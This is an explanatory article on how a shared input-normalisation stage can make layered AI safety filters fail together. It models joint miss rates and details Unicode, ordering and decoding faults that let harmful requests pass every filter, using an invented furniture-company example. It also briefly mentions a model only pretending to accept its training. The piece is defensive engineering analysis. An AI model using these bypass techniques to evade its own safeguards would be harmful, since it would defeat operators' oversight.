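# Shared input normalisation as a single point of failure in layered AI safety filters

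## How an input reaches several safety filters

A safety filter is any check that can block a request to an AI model or an answer from it. Organisations that run services such as chat assistants and coding tools on large language models often use several filters together: a list of forbidden patterns, a small classifier, and perhaps a second language model that judges the text against a written policy. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth. They expect different filters to make different mistakes, and some evidence supports this. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple word-counting classifier with a small neural network and found that only 23% of their errors overlapped on prompts from the same sources as the training data.

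Filters often read a copy of the request that an earlier step has decoded, parsed, cleaned up or cut to length, rather than the request itself. When two or more filters read the output of the same step, that step is a shared stage, and an error in it reaches all of them, however different they are.

Engineers call such a component a single point of failure. CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, defines this as any individual component (hardware, software, vendor or service) whose compromise or disruption could disrupt critical operations. The agency's example is the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the largest processor of medical claims in the United States, which disrupted the work of hospitals, pharmacies and insurers across the country. A shared stage can fail less noticeably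 than this if it keeps running but passes on well-formed text that is wrong.

### From raw bytes to the target model

In an invented example, a furniture company runs a help-desk assistant whose filters should block any question about an unreleased table code-named Café. A customer sends the message "When does Café go on sale?" The message goes through several steps before it can reach the target model, which is the AI model that the filters protect and that acts on the input.

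The company's server receives a series of bytes. Decoding turns them into characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, the letter é takes up two bytes. A decoder that wrongly assumed the older Latin-1 encoding would read those bytes as two separate characters, turning "Café" into "CafÃ©".

The next step is the parser, the code that turns raw input into a structure. A chat request normally holds a list of messages, each with a role (the operator's standing instructions, the user or the assistant). It may also hold attached files, images or tool calls, which are the model's requests to run another program. The parser determines which role each piece of text belongs to and which fields exist. An attachment usually travels as encoded text inside one of those fields, so the pipeline has to return to decoding after the parser finds it.

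Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows two spellings of é: one character, or a plain e followed by a separate accent. On the screen they look identical. A program that compares strings character by character treats them as different words. Normalisation rewrites both into one standard spelling, the canonical form, so that a rule against "Café" needs only one entry. (Unicode offers several such forms, and the choice among them matters later.)

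Many filter models accept only a limited amount of text, so the service next cuts a long document off at the limit or splits it into pieces and submits each piece separately. This step leaves the customer's one-line question unchanged.

Language models and most neural classifiers read tokens rather than characters. Tokens are the numbered units into which a tokeniser cuts the text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library, lists four steps in this process: a normaliser, a splitter that produces word-like chunks, a model that maps those chunks to numbered sub-word units, and a final step that adds special markers. According to Hugging Face's *Components*, a companion page, the normaliser is optional and may apply any of several Unicode forms or convert everything to lower case. Two filters can therefore receive the same shared copy and still work from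 different text, for example, if one tokeniser lower-cases "Café" and the other leaves it alone. The target model also has its own tokeniser.

The filters then return their results. In the simplest policy, the system blocks the request if any filter flags it and otherwise passes it to the target model.

### The kinds of filter, and where they sit

A rule set compares text with fixed patterns, such as banned words or the shape of a bank-card number. Rules are fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect, but they miss any spelling their writer did not foresee. This is a large part of why services normalise text. A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text. A language model used as a judge receives the text with a written policy and returns a verdict. It can use context, for instance to distinguish a news report about violence from a threat.

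The cheapest fine-tuned neural classifier that Majhi and colleagues tested cost 45 times as much per request as a simple statistical classifier, and a larger one, built on a language model with two billion parameters, cost 80 times as much. Neural filters that run on graphics processors also add tens to hundreds of milliseconds to each request. Majhi and colleagues therefore used a cascade, GuardChain, which runs pattern rules first, then a cheap classifier, then a small neural model. Each stage can block the prompt, allow it or pass it on. The cheap classifier decided 80% of prompts from familiar sources. Of the attacks from sources not in its training data, it confidently classified 72% as harmless, so the neural model never received them. Later filters in a cascade therefore depend on earlier ones, quite apart from how the text was prepared.

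A filter's position matters as much as its type. A filter in front of the target model can stop a request before the model spends any computation on it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a design for such a filter, also works with any target model, including one that the operator can reach only over the internet. The paper puts the typical delay at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds for large generative guard models and 45 to 90 milliseconds for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the target model's internal values instead of the text. However, a probe can start only once the target model has begun to process the prompt.

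A filter placed after the model judges its answer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured what such a filter adds, using a small target model, 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. With no filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts. A filter on the input alone cut this to 2.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. A tiered version, which also reviewed the output for 8.1% of all prompts, lowered those refusals to 4.0% but allowed answers to 5.6% of the harmful prompts. These results are for one filter and one small model, and the exact trade-off would differ elsewhere.

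Finally, when a model can send e-mail or query a database, a filter can intercept each tool call and check it against a policy for that tool before it runs. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, place checks here as well as on prompts and answers. They also filter what tools return, since a retrieved web page or document may contain hostile instructions.

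### Three layouts

The same set of filters can stand behind quite different plumbing. Three layouts cover most of what follows.

(a) With separate preparation, each filter takes the original request and does its own decoding, parsing and normalising. The target model also receives the original. If one filter's code doesn't handle both Unicode spellings of é, that filter will miss some questions about the Café table, but the other filters may well catch them because they use their own code.

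(b) One shared stage normalises the request and sends the result to all the filters, but the target model receives the original. If the shared stage fails to normalise the second spelling, every filter that relies on exact characters misses it. The model still answers the question, because both spellings appeared many times in its training data.

(c) The filters and the model read only the output of the shared stage, which replaces the original input. If the stage deletes text by mistake, the model does not see that text either. This removes some dangers but creates others, such as a wrong answer to a legitimate question.

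In layout (a), five filters that each call the same version of a parsing library with the same settings will produce five identical copies of the input. Any parsing error will therefore appear in all five, even though a diagram would show their preparation as separate.

A safety filter and the model behind it can interpret the same input differently. MITRE's *CWE-436*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this kind of problem as an interpretation conflict, in which one product handles inputs or steps differently from another and acts wrongly because it relies on incorrect assumptions about the other's state. Here, "interpretation mismatch" means that two components read the same bytes as different content. According to MITRE, the problem occurs mostly in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other devices that sit between two parties and decide what may pass.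 Safety filters closely fit this description. In one of the catalogue's examples, the programming language Perl treats the null character as an ordinary character, while C treats it as the end of the text. A Perl program could therefore check a whole file name and then pass it to a C function that read only the first part.

Neither side needs to contain a bug. The catalogue files the entry under faulty interaction between components that each behave correctly. Security writers usually call mismatches between parsers "parser differentials", and Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, likewise say that each module may look faultless alone. They add that these differentials are hard to find because a parser is often entangled with the code around it and proving two parsers equivalent is difficult.

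In layout (a), the mismatch with the model varies from filter to filter. In layout (b), all the filters share the same mismatch with the model, which can raise the joint miss rate, or how often an input that should be blocked passes every filter. Layout (c) removes most of that mismatch, although the tokenisers applied to the shared copy can still introduce a smaller one.

### Why teams share the stage

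The obvious reasons to prepare an input once for all the filters are to save computation and time. The saving is slight for a short chat message, because rewriting a sentence into canonical form takes very little time compared with the tens of milliseconds a neural classifier needs. It becomes significant when each filter would otherwise have to extract the text of a two-hundred-page scanned document or transcribe an hour of audio.

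Consistency is probably the stronger argument. If each filter prepares its own input, two messages that look identical may get different verdicts, and staff investigating a complaint must first work out what input each filter received. Established security advice also favours consistency. OWASP's *13.1.1 All application components use the same encodings and parsers*, a requirement from a widely used checklist for web applications, applies at all three of the checklist's assurance levels and is meant to prevent attacks that exploit differences in parsing. Read strictly, the requirement supports layout (c). A team that shares a parser among its filters but leaves the target model on a different one meets the requirement only in part.

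A shared component is also easier to maintain, because a new spelling trick or parser bug needs only one repair. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Neural Trust, base their proposal on this advantage. They describe prompt filters, data masking and other guardrails as too fragmented, and want one layer to coordinate them and give engineers a single point of policy enforcement. That layer can sit in line, either in front of the application or between the application and its model providers, or it can run as a sidecar, a helper process beside each service. They say the in-line positions make central policy simpler, while sidecars leave each service more autonomy. The case for one enforcement point is good, but if the shared component misreads an input, the error can affect every filter that relies on it.

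### Two arrangements in use

PLLuM is a family of Polish language models from a consortium of Polish research institutions. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' safeguard, Guard, as a transparent proxy that passes the user's request to the model and the model's answer back to the user. Guard filters input and output independently. It combines three trained classifiers (for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression), a dictionary and pattern filter, and a step that can prompt the model to revise its answer or refuse.

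A language detector and a privacy module run before these filters. The detector routes Polish, English or mixed text to the matching checks. The privacy module scans prompts and answers for names, addresses, telephone numbers and identity numbers and replaces them with placeholders. Kocoń and colleagues state that this module runs before correction and filtering, so the filters share an earlier rewriting step. The description does not specify whether the filters all read one parsed copy, or whether the model receives the prompt with the placeholders in it, so Guard could use layout (b) or layout (c). In the project's final test cycle, the whole stack reached 94% accuracy on both neutral and adversarial prompts, but this figure does not measure how often its parts fail together.

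The data company Databricks has a gateway that sits between an application and a model and can run several guardrails on one request, each using a language model as a judge. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* (May 2026 version, when the feature was still in beta), an operator can configure up to three blocking guardrails and one sanitising guardrail for the input, and the same for the output. The blocking guardrails run in parallel, so the slowest one determines the delay. If they all pass the request, the sanitising guardrail runs and can rewrite the prompt before the model receives it.

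The gateway sends each input guardrail only the text of the last user message, without the operator's instructions, earlier turns, tool-call contents, images or audio. Databricks says it chose this deliberately to keep the judges' inputs bounded, and acknowledges that the judges cannot detect patterns that span several messages. This is layout (b), because all the judges receive the same narrow extract while the model receives the fuller request. If the sanitising step rewrites the message, however, the model receives a version that none of the blocking guardrails judged.

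The gateway also fails closed, meaning it blocks the request when a check cannot be completed because of a timeout, an error or an unreadable reply from the judge. This protects against a judge that visibly fails. If the extraction step passes on the wrong text without raising an error, every judge still completes its check, so the rule does not apply.

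## Why one wrong reading defeats every filter behind it

Let N(x) be the text that the shared stage N produces from an original request x. Each of the filters f1, f2, f3 and so on computes its verdict from that text, so the first filter's verdict is f1(N(x)). Suppose a harmful request x and a harmless request y produce a collision, meaning that N(x) = N(y). Each filter then receives the same input for x as for y, so it must return the same verdict for both. Any rule for combining the verdicts, such as a vote or a cascade, will also give the same result for both requests.

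Suppose the furniture company's shared stage treats everything between angle brackets as web-page markup, deletes it, and closes up the gap. One customer writes "When does the table <Café> go on sale?" and another writes "When does the table go on sale?" Both messages leave the stage as the second question. The stage removes the code name before any filter runs, so a larger classifier or a better-written policy makes no difference. A language-model judge whose verdicts vary from run to run will still block the two messages equally often.

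The filters could block both messages, but the number of wrong refusals depends on how common the harmless one is. If 999 of every 1,000 requests that end up in this form are ordinary questions about a table, blocking them all would stop one harmful request and wrongly refuse 999 harmless ones. Even a designer who knew about the fault would probably let them through. To tell the two messages apart, a filter needs some information besides N(x), such as a note that the stage removed something.

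Normalisation is meant to produce collisions. The two Unicode spellings of é, for example, should come out the same. A collision is dangerous only if it merges requests that the filters should treat differently.

### What the model must still recover

Getting past the filters is only half of a successful bypass. The target model must also recover from its own input whatever N lost.

In layout (b), where the filters read N(x) and the model reads x, the model still sees "<Café>" and may reveal the release date. In layout (c), the model also reads N(x), so the fault damages the request but also keeps the harmful part from reaching the model. The model sees only a question about an unnamed table and will probably ask which one the customer means.

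This condition can fail in layout (b) too. If a message arrives in an encoding that the shared stage cannot read, the filters pass it, but it does no harm if the model cannot read it either. A more capable model probably meets the condition more often, because it can understand more misspellings, languages and file formats. Upgrading the model can therefore turn a harmless gap in the shared stage into a bypass, even if nobody changes the stage or the filters.

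A model in layout (c) may sometimes guess the missing content from the surrounding text. The clues are then still in N(x), so a good enough filter could make the same guess. If a small classifier fails to do so, a better classifier could fix the problem, but it would not help after a true collision.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose that three filters each miss 10% of harmful inputs and that their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter makes a miss by another no more likely. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose that the shared stage turns a fraction q of harmful inputs into text that all the filters pass, and that the filters perform as before on the rest. With n filters that each miss a fraction p, the joint miss rate is

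q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

For three filters and q = 1%, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times the rate without the fault. Adding a fourth filter of the same quality lowers it only to 1.01%.

| Filters, each missing 10% | No shared fault | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.09% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.10% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |

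Adding filters can't bring the joint miss rate below q, the share of harmful inputs that the shared stage misreads. When q is 1%, about 1,099 of 100,000 harmful inputs get past three filters, and the shared stage accounts for 1,000 of these. A fourth filter would stop 89 of the other 99. Halving the number of inputs that the shared stage misreads would stop about 500.

Testing one filter at a time barely reveals the problem. Each filter, tested behind the shared stage, misses 10.9% of harmful inputs instead of 10%. An engineer who multiplied three such results would predict a joint miss rate of 0.13%, but the true rate is more than eight times as high.

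The correlation between any two filters looks reassuring as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate of two filters that judge the same input as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example ρ is only about 0.08, which many people would dismiss as noise. It raises the joint miss rate of two filters from 1.19% to 1.99%, but the same fault has a much larger proportional effect on three.

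Layering is still worthwhile because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second filter without removing it. In the table, the second filter still cuts the miss rate from 10.9% to 1.99%. The 0.1% baseline is optimistic, because filters can miss the same inputs for reasons unrelated to how those inputs were prepared, as Yang (2026) found for language-model judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

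### Why q is not a fixed rate

The value q = 1% applies to harmful inputs from people who don't know about the fault. Someone who finds the fault can use it in every request, so for that person's traffic, q and the joint miss rate both approach 1, regardless of the number of filters.

If 5% of harmful requests come from people who know about the fault and the rest follow the earlier pattern, the joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.011, or about 6%. A test set collected before the fault became known would still give 1.1%.

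Shared stages are especially exposed to this because most of them are ordinary deterministic code. A judge model may miss a request once and catch it on the next attempt, but a parser that misreads a file will misread it every time. Whoever discovers the fault can also share the method with others. In practice, q stays below 1 because the fault may work only for certain kinds of content, and the operator may notice the pattern and repair the code.

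Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a similar, earlier result from Biggio, Fumera and Roli, who found that an attacker who targets a property shared by several classifiers can defeat all of them with the effort needed to defeat one. A faulty shared stage is a particularly clear case because the attacker does not need to know how the individual filters work.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

When one shared cause makes several safeguards fail, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. The simplest way to quantify it is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that disable the whole group. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its risk analysts, splits the total failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a common part, βQ.

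If a plant has two emergency generators that each fail to start on 1% of occasions, and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of occasions. But suppose 10% of each generator's failures have a shared cause (β = 10%), perhaps because both draw fuel from one tank that can become contaminated. The shared cause then stops both generators on 0.1% of occasions. Each also fails independently on 0.9% of occasions, which adds about 0.008% for both together. The plant therefore loses both generators on about 0.108% of occasions, nearly eleven times the first estimate. Adding a third generator on the same tank reduces the chance of losing them all only to about 0.1%.

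The three-filter example fits the same formula. Each filter misses 10.9% of harmful inputs in total, and one percentage point of that comes from the shared stage, so β is about 9%.

Engineers often have to choose β by judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear control systems, uses a method by Humphreys that grades a system on eight factors and converts the total into β. The worst grades give 0.3 and the best give 0.001. For three filters that each miss 10% in total, these values would give joint miss rates of about 3% and 0.11%. The scale is for plant equipment, so it shouldn't be used to set β for a filter, but the range shows how much the joint miss rate depends on a number that few operators of AI services are likely to have estimated.

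The beta factor model covers only failures of a single component or of the whole group. According to the NRC, US plant operators have mostly replaced it with models that also cover failures of part of a group, though it remains useful when data on common causes are scarce. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

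Partial sharing matters for filters too, since two of three may use the same tokeniser. Suppose that each filter misses 10% of harmful inputs. Of those misses, 90% are its own, 8% have a cause that it shares with exactly one other filter, and 2% have a cause that it shares with both. The NRC's formula for a group in which one working component out of three is enough then has three terms:

- 0.09³, or 0.07%, for three separate misses;
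- 1.5 × 0.09 × 0.008, or 0.11%, for a cause that affects two filters combined with a separate miss by the third;
- 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%, for a cause that affects all three.

The total is about 0.38%. Causes that affect only two filters contribute more to it than coincidence does.

Correlations between pairs of filters are not enough to determine how often a whole group fails together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several mathematical models of a 30-component system, all set to the same dependence between any two components. In the most demanding scenario, the average number of components that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.94 to 15, depending on the model. An operator with many filters therefore needs to know about shared causes as well as pairwise correlations.

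Using different kinds of machine doesn't remove the problem if they share a part. Nuclear plants may use both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps to supply cooling water, so that losing one power source does not stop them all. In 1998 pumps of both types failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises against modelling such shared parts explicitly, because the data are too sparse, and tells analysts to treat them as an uncertainty. A rule set and a neural classifier that rely on the same parser have much the same weakness as those pumps, except that engineers can inspect the parser and test it with millions of inputs.

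### Do AI safety techniques fail independently?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether methods for training or designing AI systems to behave safely would fail together. They begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

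Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one are all easy to add to current training. These three techniques share five of the seven failure modes, such as a model only pretending to have accepted its training, or answers being about as hard to judge as to produce. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to the techniques' reliance on the same standard sequence of training steps.

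Other combinations overlap less. Debate trains AI systems to argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal values directly. In Dung and Mai's analysis, these two techniques share only one clear failure mode, which is that good behaviour in training may carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The arithmetic applies unchanged to filters, as does the observation that techniques that look different can share a foundation. The table of failure modes does not apply, because Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and similar safeguards around a finished model. They call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on argument rather than measured failures.

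Two training techniques that share a failure mode may both fail when its conditions arise, or only one may, or neither. In a collision, however, every filter receives text identical to a harmless request, so if the service allows the harmless request, it must also allow the harmful one. The case against a faulty shared stage is therefore stronger than anything Dung and Mai can establish about training methods, but it applies only to the inputs that the stage misreads.

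Dung and Mai argue that researchers adding a safety technique should often prefer one whose failures are unrelated to those of the others, even if it is less reliable. In the three-filter example with q = 1%, adding a fourth filter that misses only 1% of harmful inputs, but reads N(x) like the rest, lowers the joint miss rate from 1.1% to 1.0%. Adding instead a filter that misses half of all harmful inputs, but reads the original request and fails independently of the others, lowers it to 0.55%.

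### When a shared stage is still worth having

A shared stage can also improve every filter. A classifier trained on ordinary text may miss a request in an unusual spelling but catch it once normalisation has restored the usual spelling. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a design for a fast prompt filter, evaluates preprocessing on encoded and restructured prompts for a similar reason. An operator who removed the shared stage to eliminate q would lose this benefit.

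Suppose that three independent filters each miss 20% of harmful inputs without the stage and 10% with it. Without the stage they jointly miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. With it they miss q + (1 − q) × 0.001. The two rates are equal when

q = (0.008 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.7%

So the stage reduces the joint miss rate as long as it misreads fewer than about 7 in every 1,000 harmful inputs.

This threshold falls quickly as the number of filters grows. With the same miss rates, it is 11% for one filter, 3% for two, 0.7% for three and 0.15% for four. Four independent filters together miss very little, so even a rare shared fault outweighs the benefit of normalisation. An operator who adds filters behind the same stage therefore needs that stage to be more reliable with each one.

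The calculation probably underestimates the miss rate without a shared stage, because it treats the filters' misses in that arrangement as independent. If none of the filters can handle a certain spelling, they all miss it, and even programs that different teams wrote independently can fail on the same inputs. Suppose that such spellings make up 2% of harmful inputs and that each filter misses 10% of the rest. The joint miss rate without the stage is then about 2.1%. A shared stage that resolves all of those spellings replaces one common cause of failure with another, so it is worth having only while its own errors affect less than 2% of harmful inputs.

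These thresholds are averages over ordinary harmful traffic. A determined attacker changes the comparison because they need to find only one usable fault in the shared stage. If the filters prepare their inputs separately, the attacker needs a single request that gets past all of them. That request is harder to find if the filters prepare inputs differently, but not if they all call the same library. So a shared stage with a very low q on ordinary traffic may still be the weakest point in the system if its faults are easy to find.

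## How text normalisation goes wrong

Normalisation can cause errors in later filters in three ways. It may leave different spellings of the same word distinct, merge spellings that mean different things, or make correct changes too early or too late. All three depend on how Unicode represents text.

### Code points and the four Unicode forms

A code point is the number that Unicode assigns to a character, usually written in base 16 after "U+". The first spelling of é is the single code point U+00E9, and the second is U+0065 for the plain e followed by U+0301 for the accent.

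The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same character and should always look and behave the same, as the two spellings of é do. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the strings may look or behave differently. For example, the single-character ligature ﬁ is compatibility equivalent to the two letters "fi", and the superscript ² is compatibility equivalent to the digit 2.

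The four normalisation forms are NFD, NFC, NFKD and NFKC. A program that applies any of them first splits characters into their parts. For NFD and NFC it uses only canonical equivalences, and for NFKD and NFKC it uses compatibility equivalences too. (The K stands for compatibility, because C already stood for composition.) The program then sorts accents into a fixed order, so that a letter with one dot above and one below always has the same sequence of code points. NFD and NFKD end there, but for NFC and NFKC the program then recombines letters and accents into single characters where it can. It does not rebuild ligatures or superscripts.

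| Original text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| e followed by an accent | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| ﬁle | ﬁle | ﬁle | file | file |
| x² | x² | x² | x2 | x2 |
| Henry Ⅳ, with the numeral as one character | Henry Ⅳ | Henry Ⅳ | Henry IV | Henry IV |

The W3C, which sets web standards, recommends NFC for all web content. NFC takes little computation, since most text is already in that form and a quick check can confirm it. The Unicode Consortium is much more cautious about the two K forms, which it says "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting text to all upper or all lower case, which helps to identify its core meaning but may remove distinctions that matter.

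Later normalisation can't undo a K form (NFKC or NFKD). According to the Unicode Consortium, any chain of normalisations that includes a K form has the same result as a single K form. If the shared stage applies NFKC, which turns "x²" into "x2", and one filter's tokeniser then applies NFC, the result is still "x2".

### Look-alikes and invisible characters

The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look identical on most screens but have different code points, and all four Unicode normalisation forms leave them distinct. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a separate standard, provides ways to detect security problems that arise from Unicode's many characters and writing systems.

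One of these is a table of about 6,565 characters, each mapped to something that looks similar, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. To compare two strings, a program uses the table to convert each into a "skeleton" and checks whether they match.

A skeleton is useful for comparison but makes poor input for most filters. The table treats m and rn as look-alikes, so it turns "lamp" into "larnp". A rule set can still match banned words if its author converts the list in the same way. A trained classifier or a language-model judge would have to recognise "larnp" as "lamp". The documentation of one implementation, on the Perl software site MetaCPAN, says the skeleton is not intended for display, storage or transmission.

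Unicode also includes invisible characters. A zero-width space marks where a line may break, and a soft hyphen marks where a word may be divided. Joiners control whether neighbouring characters connect, and other invisible characters control text direction. The four normalisation forms leave all of these in place. If "Café" contains a zero-width space, perhaps because a customer copied it from a web page, a rule that compares code points will not match it, and a tokeniser will probably split it into different tokens.

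### When the stage unifies too little

Suppose the furniture company has a second secret product, a sofa code-named Sofia, and its shared stage applies NFC. A customer copies the name from a PDF typeset with a ligature for "fi" and asks "When does Soﬁa go on sale?" NFC does not split the ligature into separate letters, so the name has four characters instead of five. The rule set searches for "Sofia", finds no match, and lets the message through. The other filters receive the same spelling and may or may not recognise it.

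The target model also receives "Soﬁa" and probably understands it, because text extracted from PDFs often contains ligatures. The shared stage has changed nothing, so the model gets the same text whether it receives the original, as in layout (b), or the stage's output, as in layout (c). Passing the canonical text to the model therefore doesn't protect against this error.

Unlike a collision, this error still lets the filters receive all the information in the message. The existing rule would catch the name if the normalisation stage used NFKC.

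A normalisation stage can also become outdated as Unicode adds characters. Since version 4.1, the Unicode Consortium has guaranteed that two versions normalise a string identically if both include all of its characters. This guarantee doesn't cover characters that an older version lacks, so software built on that version may leave a new character unchanged when current software would change it.

### When the stage erases too much

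The company might convert all text to lower case and remove accents to keep its rules short. The secret name "Café" then becomes "cafe", which is also an ordinary word in the furniture trade. One customer asks "Is the Café table out yet?" and another asks "Is the cafe table out yet?" The filters receive "is the cafe table out yet?" both times.

This is a collision. If the filters allow both questions, a model in layout (b) reads the capital letter and the accent in the original text and may reveal the release date. In layout (c), the model reads the same text as the filters and will probably describe the company's ordinary café tables.

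NFKC causes milder losses of the same kind. It turns "x²" into "x2", which looks like the name of a second variable instead of a square. If a customer asks whether a board is 1¼ inches thick, NFKC expands the fraction without adding a space before it, which gives "11⁄4", or two and three-quarters. In layout (b), only the filters receive the wrong thickness, and it is unlikely to affect their verdict. In layout (c), the model also receives it and may recommend the wrong board.

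An engineer can reduce the loss by choosing a normalisation form that changes less of the text, or by letting at least one filter read a different version of the message, such as the original.

### When the steps run in the wrong order

CWE-180, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that validate an input before converting it to its canonical form. Even if the check and the conversion are both correct, the program has checked a different text from the one it uses.

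Web pages can represent é as the code "&eacute;", and a customer who copies text from a page's source may paste "Caf&eacute;" into the chat. If the filters run before the service decodes such codes, the sequence is as follows:

1. The filters read "Caf&eacute;", and the rule against "Café" does not match.
2. The service decodes the message.
3. The model reads "Café" and answers the question.

The remedy is to run the filters after the last step that rewrites the text, or again after each rewrite. The Databricks gateway has the risky order when an operator switches on its sanitising guardrail, because that guardrail rewrites the text after the other filters have checked it.

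The order of the rewriting steps also matters. Eighteenth-century printers often used a long form of the letter s, so an old catalogue might list a "ſofa". NFKC turns the long s into an ordinary s, which gives "sofa". As paultendo points out in *confusable detection without nfkc*, the look-alike table instead maps the long s to f, the letter it resembles. If the table is applied first, the result is "fofa", and a later NFKC step has no long s left to correct. paultendo counts 31 characters on which the table and NFKC disagree.

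A less obvious mistake is to normalise a message in pieces and then join them. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalised strings may produce a string that is not normalised. Suppose a long message arrives in two parts, and the break falls between the plain e of "Café" and its separate accent. Neither part contains anything for NFC to combine, so when the service joins them, the filters receive é as two code points. An exact rule for the one-code-point spelling misses the word, but the model receives the same text and recognises it.

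Splitting a normalised string is safer than joining two, because any part of a normalised string is itself normalised, while the joined string may not be. A service should therefore join the pieces of a message, normalise the whole message, and then split it for filters with a length limit. If it has to join pieces that are already normalised, it needs to renormalise only the characters around the join.

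### Decoding until nothing changes

Some text is encoded, and a program must decode it before normalisation can help. Web addresses, for example, use percent-encoding, which represents each byte of a special character as a percent sign followed by two base-16 digits, so "Café" becomes "Caf%C3%A9". If a second program encodes the address again, each percent sign becomes "%25", giving "Caf%25C3%25A9".

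Decoding this text once gives "Caf%C3%A9", which a filter for "Café" still misses. A second pass gives "Café". A third pass changes nothing, so the text has reached a fixed point and the program can stop.

Even a single normalisation pass can help a great deal. *Reflex-Guard* looks for text in Base64, which encodes data using 64 common characters, and decodes it before classification. In a test of 100 encoded harmful prompts, its classifier caught all of them with this step and 7 without it. The test used only Base64, so it shows the benefit of decoding a format that the designer has anticipated.

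Encoded text is hard to recognise because ordinary words can look like it. The paper describes a detector that matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet. The word "sofa" matches and decodes to three meaningless bytes. The actual code is presumably stricter, but any such decoder needs to check that the result is readable before it replaces the original.

Encodings can also be nested inside one another. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) describe a scanner that checks product descriptions to protect AI shopping agents from misleading text. Without a separate decoder, it handled seven of ten kinds of disguise and formatting fully, one partly, and two not at all. They did not test nested encodings, but they say that catching them would require applying each decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning the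 result at every level.

The decoding loop needs a limit. If a message is a percent sign followed by "25" repeated thousands of times, each pass shortens it by only two characters. A message of 100,000 characters would take almost 50,000 passes to reach the fixed point. Its average length over those passes is about 50,000 characters, so the program would read roughly 2.5 billion characters to process it.

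Other decoders can make the text longer. A small compressed file may expand to thousands of times its size, so the stage also needs an output size limit. Some combinations of rules never reach a fixed point. If one rule replaces three full stops with the single character "…" and another replaces that character with three full stops, the loop will run for ever.

When a message reaches the decoding limit, the normalisation stage has no canonical form to pass on. If it passes on the half-decoded text as though it were finished, it fails open. Blocking the message or sending it to a human reviewer is safer and probably disrupts little ordinary use, since few ordinary messages are encoded more than once or twice.

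Decoding as far as possible can also be wrong. If a web developer asks "Why does your site put %20 in the address?", decoding turns the %20 into a space and removes the thing the question is about. In conventional software, the correct number of passes is the number the receiving program will perform, but a language model has no such number because it may understand an encoded word without any decoder. This is a good reason to scan every level of decoding, as Louck and colleagues propose, rather than only the final one.

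### How much a canonicaliser helps

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a canonicaliser that processes text before it reaches a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters. The classifier labels text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The canonicaliser replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, rejoins spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated characters and changes digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, e-mail addresses and numbers alone.

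One test applied six disguises in turn to 520 prompts and measured a classifier's macro F1. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of relevant texts a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro F1 is the average over the categories. The classifier scored 0.496 on the undisguised prompts and an average of 0.405 over the six disguises. The canonicaliser raised that average to 0.473, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. It also reduced the share of predictions that changed when a prompt was disguised from 8.7% to 3.0%.

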